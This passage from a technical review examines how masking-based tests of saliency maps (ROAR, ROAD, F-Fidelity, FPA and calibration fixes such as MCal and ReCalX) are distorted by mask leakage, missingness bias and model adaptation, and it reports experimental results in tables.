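The left-hand side is the information about the class in the masked image, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information the image provides beyond the mask, which is what the test should measure. I(C; M) is the information the mask provides by itself. The last term is what the mask would add for someone who already has the masked image. If the mask is plainly visible in the image, that term is zero, and all the information the mask provides about the class counts towards the result.

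For two equally common classes, the amount of information the masked image carries about the class confines the best possible accuracy to a fairly narrow range. If the image carries 0.5 bits, that accuracy lies between 75% and 89%.

Rong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A correct map marks the object, which the tester then covers completely. Assume the background is the same in both classes.

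| | Flat colour | Replacement that hides the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed by the image beyond the mask | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Revealed by the mask | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Revealed by the mask but not visible in the image | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Total revealed by the masked image | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Best accuracy after retraining | 100% | 50% |

If the mask is a flat colour, a patch on the left reveals that the class is "left". The retrained network is then always right even though no part of the object remains, so the correct map gets the worst possible ROAR score. Under LIF masking, leakage raises a map's score instead. A map would score perfectly, whatever the pixels showed, if it caused masking to start from the top for one class and from the bottom for the other.

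To see how much real masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images. A second small network could identify almost perfectly which pixels had been filled with a fixed colour, so the masks were also easy to recover from the masked images. Anyone who uses ROAR can repeat the mask-only test. If the accuracy is well above chance, the ROAR score may depend heavily on the mask shapes.

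### Noisy linear imputation

Rong and colleagues propose a replacement that makes the mask harder to see. It estimates each masked pixel from its eight neighbours:

1. Write an equation for each masked pixel that sets it equal to a weighted average of its neighbours. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, so the weights add up to 1.
2. Insert the known values. Where masked pixels touch, each appears as an unknown in the other's equation.
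3. Solve all the equations for the image together. This is fast even with many missing pixels, because each equation contains only a few of them.
4. Add a little random noise (σ = 0.1), so that a network can't recognise masked pixels by the fact that they are exact averages.

For example, suppose that two masked pixels, p and q, lie side by side on a vertical border between a dark area with the value 0.2 and a light area with the value 0.8. The equations are

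p = (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + q)/6 + (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8)/12

q = (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + p)/6 + (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8)/12,

which give p ≈ 0.37 and q ≈ 0.63 before the noise. The filled pixels blend in well. They also restore a softened version of the border, so the replacement puts back some of the information that the mask was meant to remove.

Rong and colleagues also tried a generative network. It hid the mask even better, but it took longer to train and sometimes added features that were not in the original image, such as new patterns on a dog's body.

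### Remove and Debias

ROAD (Remove And Debias) replaces masked pixels using noisy linear imputation and evaluates the original network without retraining it. The rationale is that retraining hardly changes the ranking of saliency methods when pixels are replaced this way. Rong and colleagues compared rankings of eight methods on CIFAR-10 and Food 101 using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings.

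| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, fixed colour | CIFAR-10, imputation | Food 101, fixed colour | Food 101, imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIF and LIF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| MIF and LIF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With and without retraining, MIF | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, LIF | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last two rows support skipping the retraining, which saves a lot of time. On CIFAR-10, evaluating one saliency method took 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 33 seconds with ROAD.

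The evidence for agreement between the masking orders is much weaker. On Food 101, ROAD's MIF and LIF rankings were unrelated, and masking with a fixed colour without retraining gave better agreement. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and point out that the curves lay close together, so small differences could reorder the methods. They also note, correctly, that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because one method may be better at finding important pixels and another at finding unimportant ones. But this also makes agreement weaker evidence that the test is working.

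### What ROAD does not remove

Rankings can be similar even when accuracies differ. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, after half the pixels were masked in MIF order using the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients. The original network scored 84.5% on unmasked images.

| | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour | 14.7 | 75.0 |
| Noisy linear imputation | 45.6 | 67.5 |

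Imputation narrows the gap from 60 points to 22. The remaining 22 points could come from masking artifacts or from features that the retrained network found and the original ignored. ROAD can't distinguish the two, so a tester still needs control masks or a bound to know how much of an accuracy loss is due to artifacts.

The last column also suggests that leakage was only part of ROAR's problem for this map. Hiding the mask lowered the retrained accuracy by 7.5 points, to 67.5%. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from leakage that survived the imputation. The rest must come from the pixels, either those left unmasked or the softened copies of masked pixels that imputation restores.

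ROAD also remains sensitive to the shape of the mask. In the 2026 version of their paper, Song and colleagues slightly blurred existing saliency maps or replaced each saliency score with the highest one nearby. Neither operation uses the model or the picture, so neither can add information about the model. They tested each operation in 81 cases, covering nine maps, three datasets and three masked fractions. Blurring improved the average benchmark score in 76 cases under ROAR and 78 under ROAD. Taking the highest nearby saliency score improved it in 74 cases under ROAR and 76 under ROAD. Some of these differences were small.

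*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found a sign of this. Its method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM under ROAR, but about as well after the researchers smoothed its maps.

However, blurring a map may be a fair way to improve it. If the map's scores are noisy, averaging neighbouring scores can bring the ranking closer to the right one without adding any information. The experiments with smoothed maps therefore don't prove that their better results were undeserved. Comparing two random masks avoids this difficulty. Song and colleagues retrained networks on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, after masking either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

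| Fraction masked | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.6 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| One rectangle | 65.9 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

The rectangle removes more information than the scattered pixels because it can cover the whole bird. It would therefore look like an excellent saliency map by comparison, even though neither mask depends on the model.

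This casts doubt on the size of squared SmoothGrad's lead in ROAR. Hooker and colleagues observed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad seem to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels spread over the image. With squared SmoothGrad, accuracy on Birdsnap fell to 33.0% at t = 50% and 12.4% at t = 90%, no lower than with the random rectangle on CUB-200. The datasets differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but random pixels were clearly too easy a control for such compact masks. A better control would use borrowed masks, with one network trained on images with their own masks and another on images with shifted masks from other pictures. Comparing the two accuracies this way doubles the number of training runs.

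An easier precaution is to report how rough each method's masks are. Song and colleagues measured roughness by how often neighbouring mask values differ, and this measure explained between 82% and 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy across methods. A tester can also blur every map by the same amount and run the test again. If a method's lead disappears, it may have come from the smoothness of its masks.

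ROAD's consistency has not carried over well to other settings either. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) finds that ROAD does no better than simple baselines across a wider range of models and datasets. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), reports that ROAD's rankings vary with the model, the dataset and the number of training epochs, though the 2024 paper found stable rankings across checkpoints from a single training run. A ROAD ranking published for one network is therefore weak evidence about another. The test takes half a minute per method on small images, so there is little reason not to rerun it.

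## Preparing one model to accept masked inputs

ROAR trains new networks for every saliency map, and each network can learn from the shapes of that map's masks. Training or fine-tuning one model on randomly placed masks and then testing every map on it takes less computation. This prepares the model for masked inputs without teaching it which mask shapes go with which class, because the training masks don't come from any map. But training also changes the model, so the tester has to check whether it still relies on the same features as the original.

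### Missingness bias

Masking can push a network towards particular classes as well as making it less accurate. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this missingness bias. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out an increasing number of patches. Before masking, ResNet-50's predictions were spread about evenly over the 1,000 classes. With half the patches blacked out at random, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network was probably responding to the mask, since a photograph covered in black squares looks a little like a crossword puzzle.

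ResNet-50 changed many of its predictions even when the least salient patches were masked first, so the bias did not depend on masking the object. Once a quarter of the picture was masked, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones. Other flat colours and random noise gave similar results. A blur with σ = 10 reduced the bias but did not remove it, and it left many pictures roughly recognisable.

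Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that masking random patches lowered ResNet-50's accuracy faster than masking the most salient patches first. They explain that salient patches tend to be close together, while random patches are scattered and resemble a maze when blacked out. Random patches are therefore a poor control here, as random pixels were for Srinivas and Fleuret.

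A common measure of missingness bias compares how often the model predicts each class before and after masking. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, write it as a Kullback-Leibler divergence,

bias = Σ q_c · log(q_c / p_c),

where p_c is the share of unmasked inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q_c is the share after random masking. If a model calls half of all scans "healthy" before masking and 90% afterwards, the bias is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37, using natural logarithms. A value of zero doesn't prove that masking is harmless. If it turns as many tumours into healthy scans as healthy scans into tumours, the shares stay the same and the measure misses every error.

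### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

A convolutional network needs a value at every pixel, but a vision transformer attaches a position code to each patch and can process any number of patches. Jain and colleagues therefore removed the masked patches instead of replacing them.

They compared ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) with ViT-S, a transformer of similar size (22 million), training both with the same basic data augmentation. With half the patches dropped, ViT-S still spread its predictions about evenly over the classes. It usually kept its original prediction, and when it didn't, the new class was often related to the old one. Training ViT-S with half the patches missing hardly changed this behaviour, whereas the same kind of training changed ResNet-50 a lot.

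Part of the improvement comes from the transformer itself. When Jain and colleagues blacked out image patches, ViT-S was already much less biased than ResNet-50, and dropping the patches instead reduced the bias further. Blacking out regions can still mislead a transformer, however. In one of Sridhar and colleagues' examples, a transformer correctly found a brain tumour in a scan but answered "healthy" after irrelevant regions were blacked out, with the tumour still visible.

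Dropping patches suits coarse saliency maps better than fine ones. Jain and colleagues drop a whole patch if any of its pixels is masked. Masking 20% of the pixels at random would therefore remove practically every patch, so the tester has to average the saliency scores within each patch first. The remaining patches keep their positional encodings, so the model could still recognise the shape of the removed region.

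#### Whether the masking test improves

Jain and colleagues also checked whether a masking test could distinguish good maps from bad ones. They used LIME, a saliency method that masks 1,000 random combinations of patches and fits a linear model to the resulting class scores. For each network, they tested maps made for that network, for a copy trained from a different random start, and for the other type of network, as well as random maps.

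On the ordinary ResNet-50, masking the top patches changed predictions at about the same rate for all four sets of maps. On ViT-S with dropped patches, the network's own maps did best, followed by those of the separately trained copy. After ResNet-50 was trained with half the patches blacked out, the test also distinguished its own maps from the others.

This is good evidence that familiarity with masks makes the test more informative. But LIME also relies on masking, so the training may have improved the ResNet's maps as well as the test of them.

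### Feature perturbation augmentation

Brocki and Chung apply the same idea to masks of single pixels. Their feature perturbation augmentation (FPA) adds masked pictures to the training data, using the replacement that the tester will use later. In their experiments, this was zero, which meant mid-grey for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and the average colour for Food 101. The procedure is as follows:

1. Select each batch of training pictures for masking with a probability of 0.5.
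2. For a selected batch, draw a masking rate between 0 and 0.3, and set each pixel to zero with that probability.
3. With a probability of 0.01, extend a masked pixel into a square of zeros with a random side of 1 to 10 pixels.
4. Train on the masked and unmasked batches with the correct labels.

These settings, used for ImageNet and Food 101, mask about 20% of a selected picture on average and about 38% at the highest rate. CIFAR-10 pictures are much smaller, so their squares have sides of at most 3 pixels.

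Brocki and Chung trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, another on Food 101 and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Preparing the models to accept masked inputs slightly reduced their accuracy on unmasked images, from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet, from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food 101 and from 93.0% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10.

With FPA, the class score fell more slowly under MIF masking. Under LIF masking with signed maps, it rose before it fell (as noted in the section on the upper bound). A network that was also trained on masked pictures, but with one blank rectangle in each, showed neither change.

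FPA also changed the ranking of saliency methods. The next table shows the area between the LIF and MIF curves on Food 101, where a larger area is better. The ranks are out of nine maps, and the 95% margins are at most 1.0. "Signed" maps multiply the gradient by the input and keep the sign, while "absolute" maps ignore the sign.

| | Ordinary training | Rank | With FPA | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
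| Squared SmoothGrad | 31.2 | 1 | 31.3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, signed | 30.3 | 2 | 69.4 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 22.6 | 4 | 29.4 | 5 |
| Vanilla gradient, absolute | 15.5 | 6 (tied) | 24.8 | 8 (tied) |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 11.6 | 8 | 67.7 | 2 |
| Gradient × input, signed | 8.7 | 9 | 66.0 | 3 |

The area also rose for the signed maps on the other datasets. For signed Integrated Gradients, it went from 15.9 to 61.8 on ImageNet and from 14.0 to 59.6 on CIFAR-10.

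Brocki and Chung conclude that signed maps describe the model more accurately, and that artifacts had hidden this in ordinary networks. They add that rapid switches between positive and negative scores, which many researchers treat as noise, may reflect how the network works.

But the two columns describe different networks, each with its own maps. Training on zeroed pixels may have led the FPA network to add up evidence pixel by pixel, as a linear model does. For a linear model, gradient × input exactly predicts the effect of zeroing pixels, so it would fit such a network better, and its score would rise even if artifacts had never hidden its quality. The new ranking is therefore a sound guide for someone who will use the FPA network, but weaker evidence about an ordinary network already in use.

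### F-Fidelity

F-Fidelity is meant for a model that already exists. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, compute the saliency maps on the original model f but test them on a fine-tuned copy, f_r. They fine-tune the copy by minimising

E[L(f_r(X − P_β·X), Y)],

where L is the usual training loss, Y is the correct label and P_β is a random mask that selects up to a share β of the input. The default is β = 0.1. One copy serves for every saliency method, because the masks don't depend on any map.

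The test also limits how much it masks. Let N be the number of elements in the input, such as pixels, and s the number that the map marks as important. The test masks a random selection of the marked elements, containing

k⁺ = min(α·s, β·N)

of them, with α = 0.5 by default. The MIF version of the score is

FFid⁺ = average of [1(y = f_r(x)) − P(y = f_r(x⁺))].

The first term is 1 if the copy classifies the full input x correctly and 0 otherwise. The second is the probability of a correct answer after the random masking. Zheng and colleagues estimate this probability from 50 masks per input. A high FFid⁺ is good. The LIF version, FFid⁻, masks min(α·(N − s), β·N) of the unmarked elements, and a low value is good.

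For a 1,024-pixel CIFAR image, the limit is about 102 pixels. If the map marks 100 pixels, the MIF version masks 50. If the map marks 512, half would be 256, which exceeds the limit, so the MIF version masks only about 102. An ordinary masking test would mask all 512.

#### Finding the number of important features

The limit is also useful because it lowers FFid⁺ when s is too large. Suppose a picture has c₁ equally important pixels and the rest matter less. As s grows towards c₁, the test masks more of the important pixels and FFid⁺ rises. Once s exceeds both c₁ and (β/α)·N, the test still masks β·N pixels but draws them from a growing pool that includes more of the less important ones, so FFid⁺ falls.

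Zheng and colleagues prove this for maps based on Shapley values, the rule from game theory that SHAP uses. The proof assumes that pixels fall into groups of fixed size, that the classifier's accuracy depends only on how many pixels remain in each group, and that a pixel in a higher group outweighs any number of pixels in lower groups. It also assumes that the fine-tuned copy makes the best possible use of the remaining pixels.

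The curve is roughly flat between c₁ and (β/α)·N. The tester knows the second value and can move it by changing β, so the end that stays in place marks c₁. Zheng and colleagues tried this on coloured handwritten digits that filled 10% to 25% of the picture. The curves turned gradually instead of sharply, but the tester could still read the digit's size from them. Real photographs rarely have such clear groups, and a poor map would make the turning point meaningless.

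#### Recognising deliberately worsened maps

To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues took an existing saliency map and mixed in increasing amounts of random noise. This gave six versions, from the original to the noisiest, and a good test should rank them in that order. They repeated the ranking with between 5% and 95% of the input marked as important, and combined the results into one score for each version.

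The next table shows how well the MIF scores matched the known order, where 1 means a perfect match and −1 means a reversed order. R-Fidelity is an earlier test that masks a random part of the marked elements but uses the original model. PAM contains sensor recordings of human activities, Boiler recordings for detecting mechanical faults, SST2 sentences from film reviews, and BoolQ yes-or-no questions. LayerCAM is related to Grad-CAM.

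| Data and network | Map | Ordinary masking | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Squared SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | LayerCAM | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet | Squared SmoothGrad | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet | Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
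| PAM, convolutional | Integrated Gradients | −0.78 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boiler, recurrent | Integrated Gradients | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST2, transformer | Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BoolQ, transformer | Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ordinary masking nearly reversed the order of the Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100. Noise breaks Grad-CAM's compact masks into scattered pixels, which probably disturb the network more, so the worse maps seemed better. F-Fidelity was the only test that got this order mostly right, but its score of 0.60 is far from perfect, and its 0.26 for LayerCAM is poor.

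Under LIF masking, all four tests ordered the image maps correctly. Their results differed more on the sensor recordings. On PAM with the convolutional network, ROAR scored −0.71, while the other three scored at least 0.96. On Boiler with the recurrent network, ordinary masking scored 0.22, ROAR 0.36, R-Fidelity 0.53 and F-Fidelity 0.86.

R-Fidelity matched F-Fidelity in every row except those for Grad-CAM and LayerCAM on CIFAR-100. Masking fewer elements therefore accounts for much of the improvement. It requires no training, so a tester who can't fine-tune the model can still do it.

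These trials are also easier than comparing real saliency methods, because every version comes from the same map and the differences in noise are large. When Zheng and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with vanilla gradient on Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored better on both FFid⁺ (0.229 against 0.202) and FFid⁻ (0.055 against 0.105). They expected this because Grad-CAM's maps look more focused, but nobody knows which of the two methods should rank higher.

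#### When fine-tuning is worth the cost

Zheng and colleagues suggest masking a few random elements first to see how much accuracy falls. Their results, in per cent, were as follows:

| | Original, unmasked | Original, 10% masked | Fine-tuned, unmasked | Fine-tuned, 10% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 73.2 | 41.8 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| CIFAR-100, transformer | 50.3 | 39.9 | 46.9 | 47.3 |
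| Boiler, recurrent | 80.1 | 61.5 | 77.2 | 73.2 |
| Boiler, convolutional | 82.2 | 57.9 | 86.4 | 63.9 |
| SST2, recurrent | 82.5 | 79.8 | 82.7 | 79.2 |
| SST2, transformer | 80.9 | 73.3 | 80.7 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuning removed almost all of the ResNet's 31-point loss. The recurrent text model had lost less than 3 points before fine-tuning, so it gained nothing from it, and ordinary masking had already ranked its maps correctly. The convolutional model on Boiler still lost more than 22 points on masked inputs after fine-tuning.

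Comparing two saliency methods on Tiny-ImageNet took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR. F-Fidelity's one-time fine-tuning took 2,925 seconds, and each method adds about 550, so comparing ten methods would take about 8,400 seconds, compared with roughly 37,000 for ROAR. The fine-tuning ran for 100 epochs, as many as the original training.

### How an adapted model can differ from the original

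F-Fidelity tests the original's maps on a different model, so the main objection to ROAR applies to it as well.

Suppose there are two equally common classes and two features, A and B. A alone gives the right class 95% of the time and B alone 90%, and their errors are independent. When the features disagree, A is more likely to be right, so a model trained on complete inputs gains no accuracy by using B. Random masks sometimes hide A during training, so the adapted model learns to use B when A is missing.

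| | Original model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing masked | 95% | 95% |
| A masked (correct map) | 50% | 90% |
| B masked (wrong map) | 95% | 95% |

The correct map still leads on the adapted model, but by 5 points instead of 45. With sampling error or a few remaining artifacts, the tester might miss a difference this small. The original model's fall to 50% came entirely from information loss, and adaptation has hidden most of that loss.

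#### Checking that the two models agree

Similar accuracy is weak evidence that two models agree. The original ResNet on CIFAR-100 scored 73.2% and its fine-tuned copy 73.1%, which guarantees only that both were right on at least 46% of the pictures. The tester should compare predictions picture by picture, including the errors, and then the class probabilities. Zheng and colleagues found high agreement on unmasked pictures. With a larger β, the copy withstood masking better but agreed less with the original, so it makes sense to use the smallest β that removes most of the loss under random masking.

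The saliency maps of the original model and its fine-tuned copy should also agree. Zheng and colleagues show Grad-CAM maps from both models that highlight similar regions, but a few similar heatmaps are weak evidence of this. It is better to measure rank correlation over many images and include a separately trained network of the same design for comparison. If the original's maps correlate no better with the copy's than with the separate network's, fine-tuning has probably changed the model too much.

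The experiment with four sets of maps suggests another check. The tester can run the masking test on the adapted model using its own maps, the original model's maps and a separately trained network's maps. The original model's maps should do nearly as well as the adapted model's own and clearly better than the separate network's.

None of these checks would reveal the fallback on B in the example, because the two models behave identically while A is visible. Detecting it requires pictures in which A is missing for a natural reason, such as a goldfish whose head is behind a plant. If the copy recognises many more of these than the original, it has learned to use evidence other than A.

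### Training masks that differ from the tested masks

A model that has learned to handle one kind of mask may still fail on another. Under pixel masking, the class scores of the network trained with blank rectangles fell as quickly as those of an ordinary network.

F-Fidelity matches the amount of masking in fine-tuning to the amount in testing, but not its arrangement. During fine-tuning, a 10 by 10 block of pixels loses up to about 10 pixels on average, and rarely as many as 20. If a compact saliency map marks that block, the test can mask 50 of its pixels. The difference in arrangement may be why F-Fidelity did worse on CIFAR-100 with Grad-CAM and LayerCAM than with squared SmoothGrad, whose masks are more scattered, but it doesn't explain the perfect result for Grad-CAM on Tiny-ImageNet.

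Training on random patches of many sizes, as well as single pixels, would cover more of the masks that saliency methods produce. The tester can then run each method's borrowed masks on the adapted model. If one method's borrowed masks still lower accuracy much more than another's, the model has not adapted equally well to both methods' masks, and the comparison needs the corrections from the sections on control masks and bounds.

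Training on random masks also doesn't stop a model from recognising an object by the outline of its mask, such as a mask shaped like a giraffe. For this reason, Balasubramanian and Feizi argue that training on masked pictures is not enough to prevent a model from relying on the mask's shape. Brocki and Chung add that random masks protect only against random disturbances, and suggest adversarial training for masks that exploit a weakness of the network.

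### Correcting the bias without retraining

Balasubramanian and Feizi change how a convolutional network processes an image without changing its weights. Their method, layer masking, carries the mask through the network. Before each convolution, it fills a narrow strip inside the hole with averages of the neighbouring values so that the filter doesn't detect a false edge. It then discards outputs that depend only on masked positions, and the final average includes only the remaining positions. With layer masking, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet with up to half of each image's 16 by 16 patches removed at random.

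The method is less suited to masks of single pixels. An output counts as unmasked if any of its inputs is unmasked, and the first filter in ResNet-50 covers 7 by 7 pixels. An isolated masked pixel therefore disappears from the mask after one layer, and the method does little more than fill it in from its neighbours.

Two recent methods correct only the model's output. Sridhar and colleagues pass the class scores z through a small linear layer,

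R(z) = W·z + b,

and fit W and b so that the corrected prediction for a randomly masked input matches the original prediction for the complete one. The original network stays fixed. For four types of brain scan, the layer has only 20 parameters, and fitting takes seconds. With 1,000 classes it has about a million, so the tester needs more data or a simpler layer.

Sridhar and colleagues report that this method, called MCal, often reduced missingness bias more than retraining did on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. But they fitted a separate layer for each masked fraction and retrained the model in only one way, with each feature missing half the time. A single layer for all fractions usually did worse than retraining. Retraining also did best on brain scans, where it reduced the bias to 0.0007.

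The correction can only use the information left in the class scores. If masking makes the network predict "healthy" too often but the score for "tumour" is still higher than usual, the layer can restore the right answer. No correction to the scores can do this once they no longer depend on the tumour. MCal learns from random masks, so the objections about unfamiliar mask shapes apply to it as well.

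*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) makes an even smaller change. Its method, ReCalX, divides all class scores by a single number T before converting them into probabilities, with a different T for each range of masked fractions. If the network is too confident on heavily masked inputs, T is above 1 for those inputs. With two classes whose scores differ by 4, T = 2 lowers the top class's probability from 98% to 88%.

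ReCalX divides every class score by the same positive number, which never changes which class scores highest. It therefore preserves the original predictions, but it also leaves accuracy unchanged, along with F, U and the bounds, which depend on accuracy. It can affect only tests that record probabilities, such as Deletion and Insertion.

Decker and colleagues justify the method with a formula for how much the features in a set S improve the model's predictions when everything else is masked:

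v(S) = D(P_Y ‖ f_∅) + I(f_S; Y) − CE(f_S).

The first term measures how much the model's output on a fully masked input differs from the true class frequencies. The second measures how much information its output on the partly masked input carries about the correct class, and the last measures the error in its confidence scores. ReCalX reduces the last term and preserves the second.

This split differs from the similar one between information loss and artifact loss. If artifacts make the network predict "maze" with the same scores for every picture, I(f_S; Y) is zero even though the goldfish is still visible. The formula counts that as missing information, whereas F = F_I + F_A counts it as artifact loss.

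When a model is available only through a provider's interface, fine-tuning and layer masking are usually impossible, but MCal and ReCalX can still be used if the provider returns class scores. Sridhar and colleagues applied MCal to GPT-4o-mini on selected medical exam questions. In one example, the corrected LIME map gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of poisoning by the drug in the question. They say that medical experts would still need to confirm such changes. If the provider returns only the predicted class, the tester can still use control masks and the upper bound, because both need only the model's predictions.
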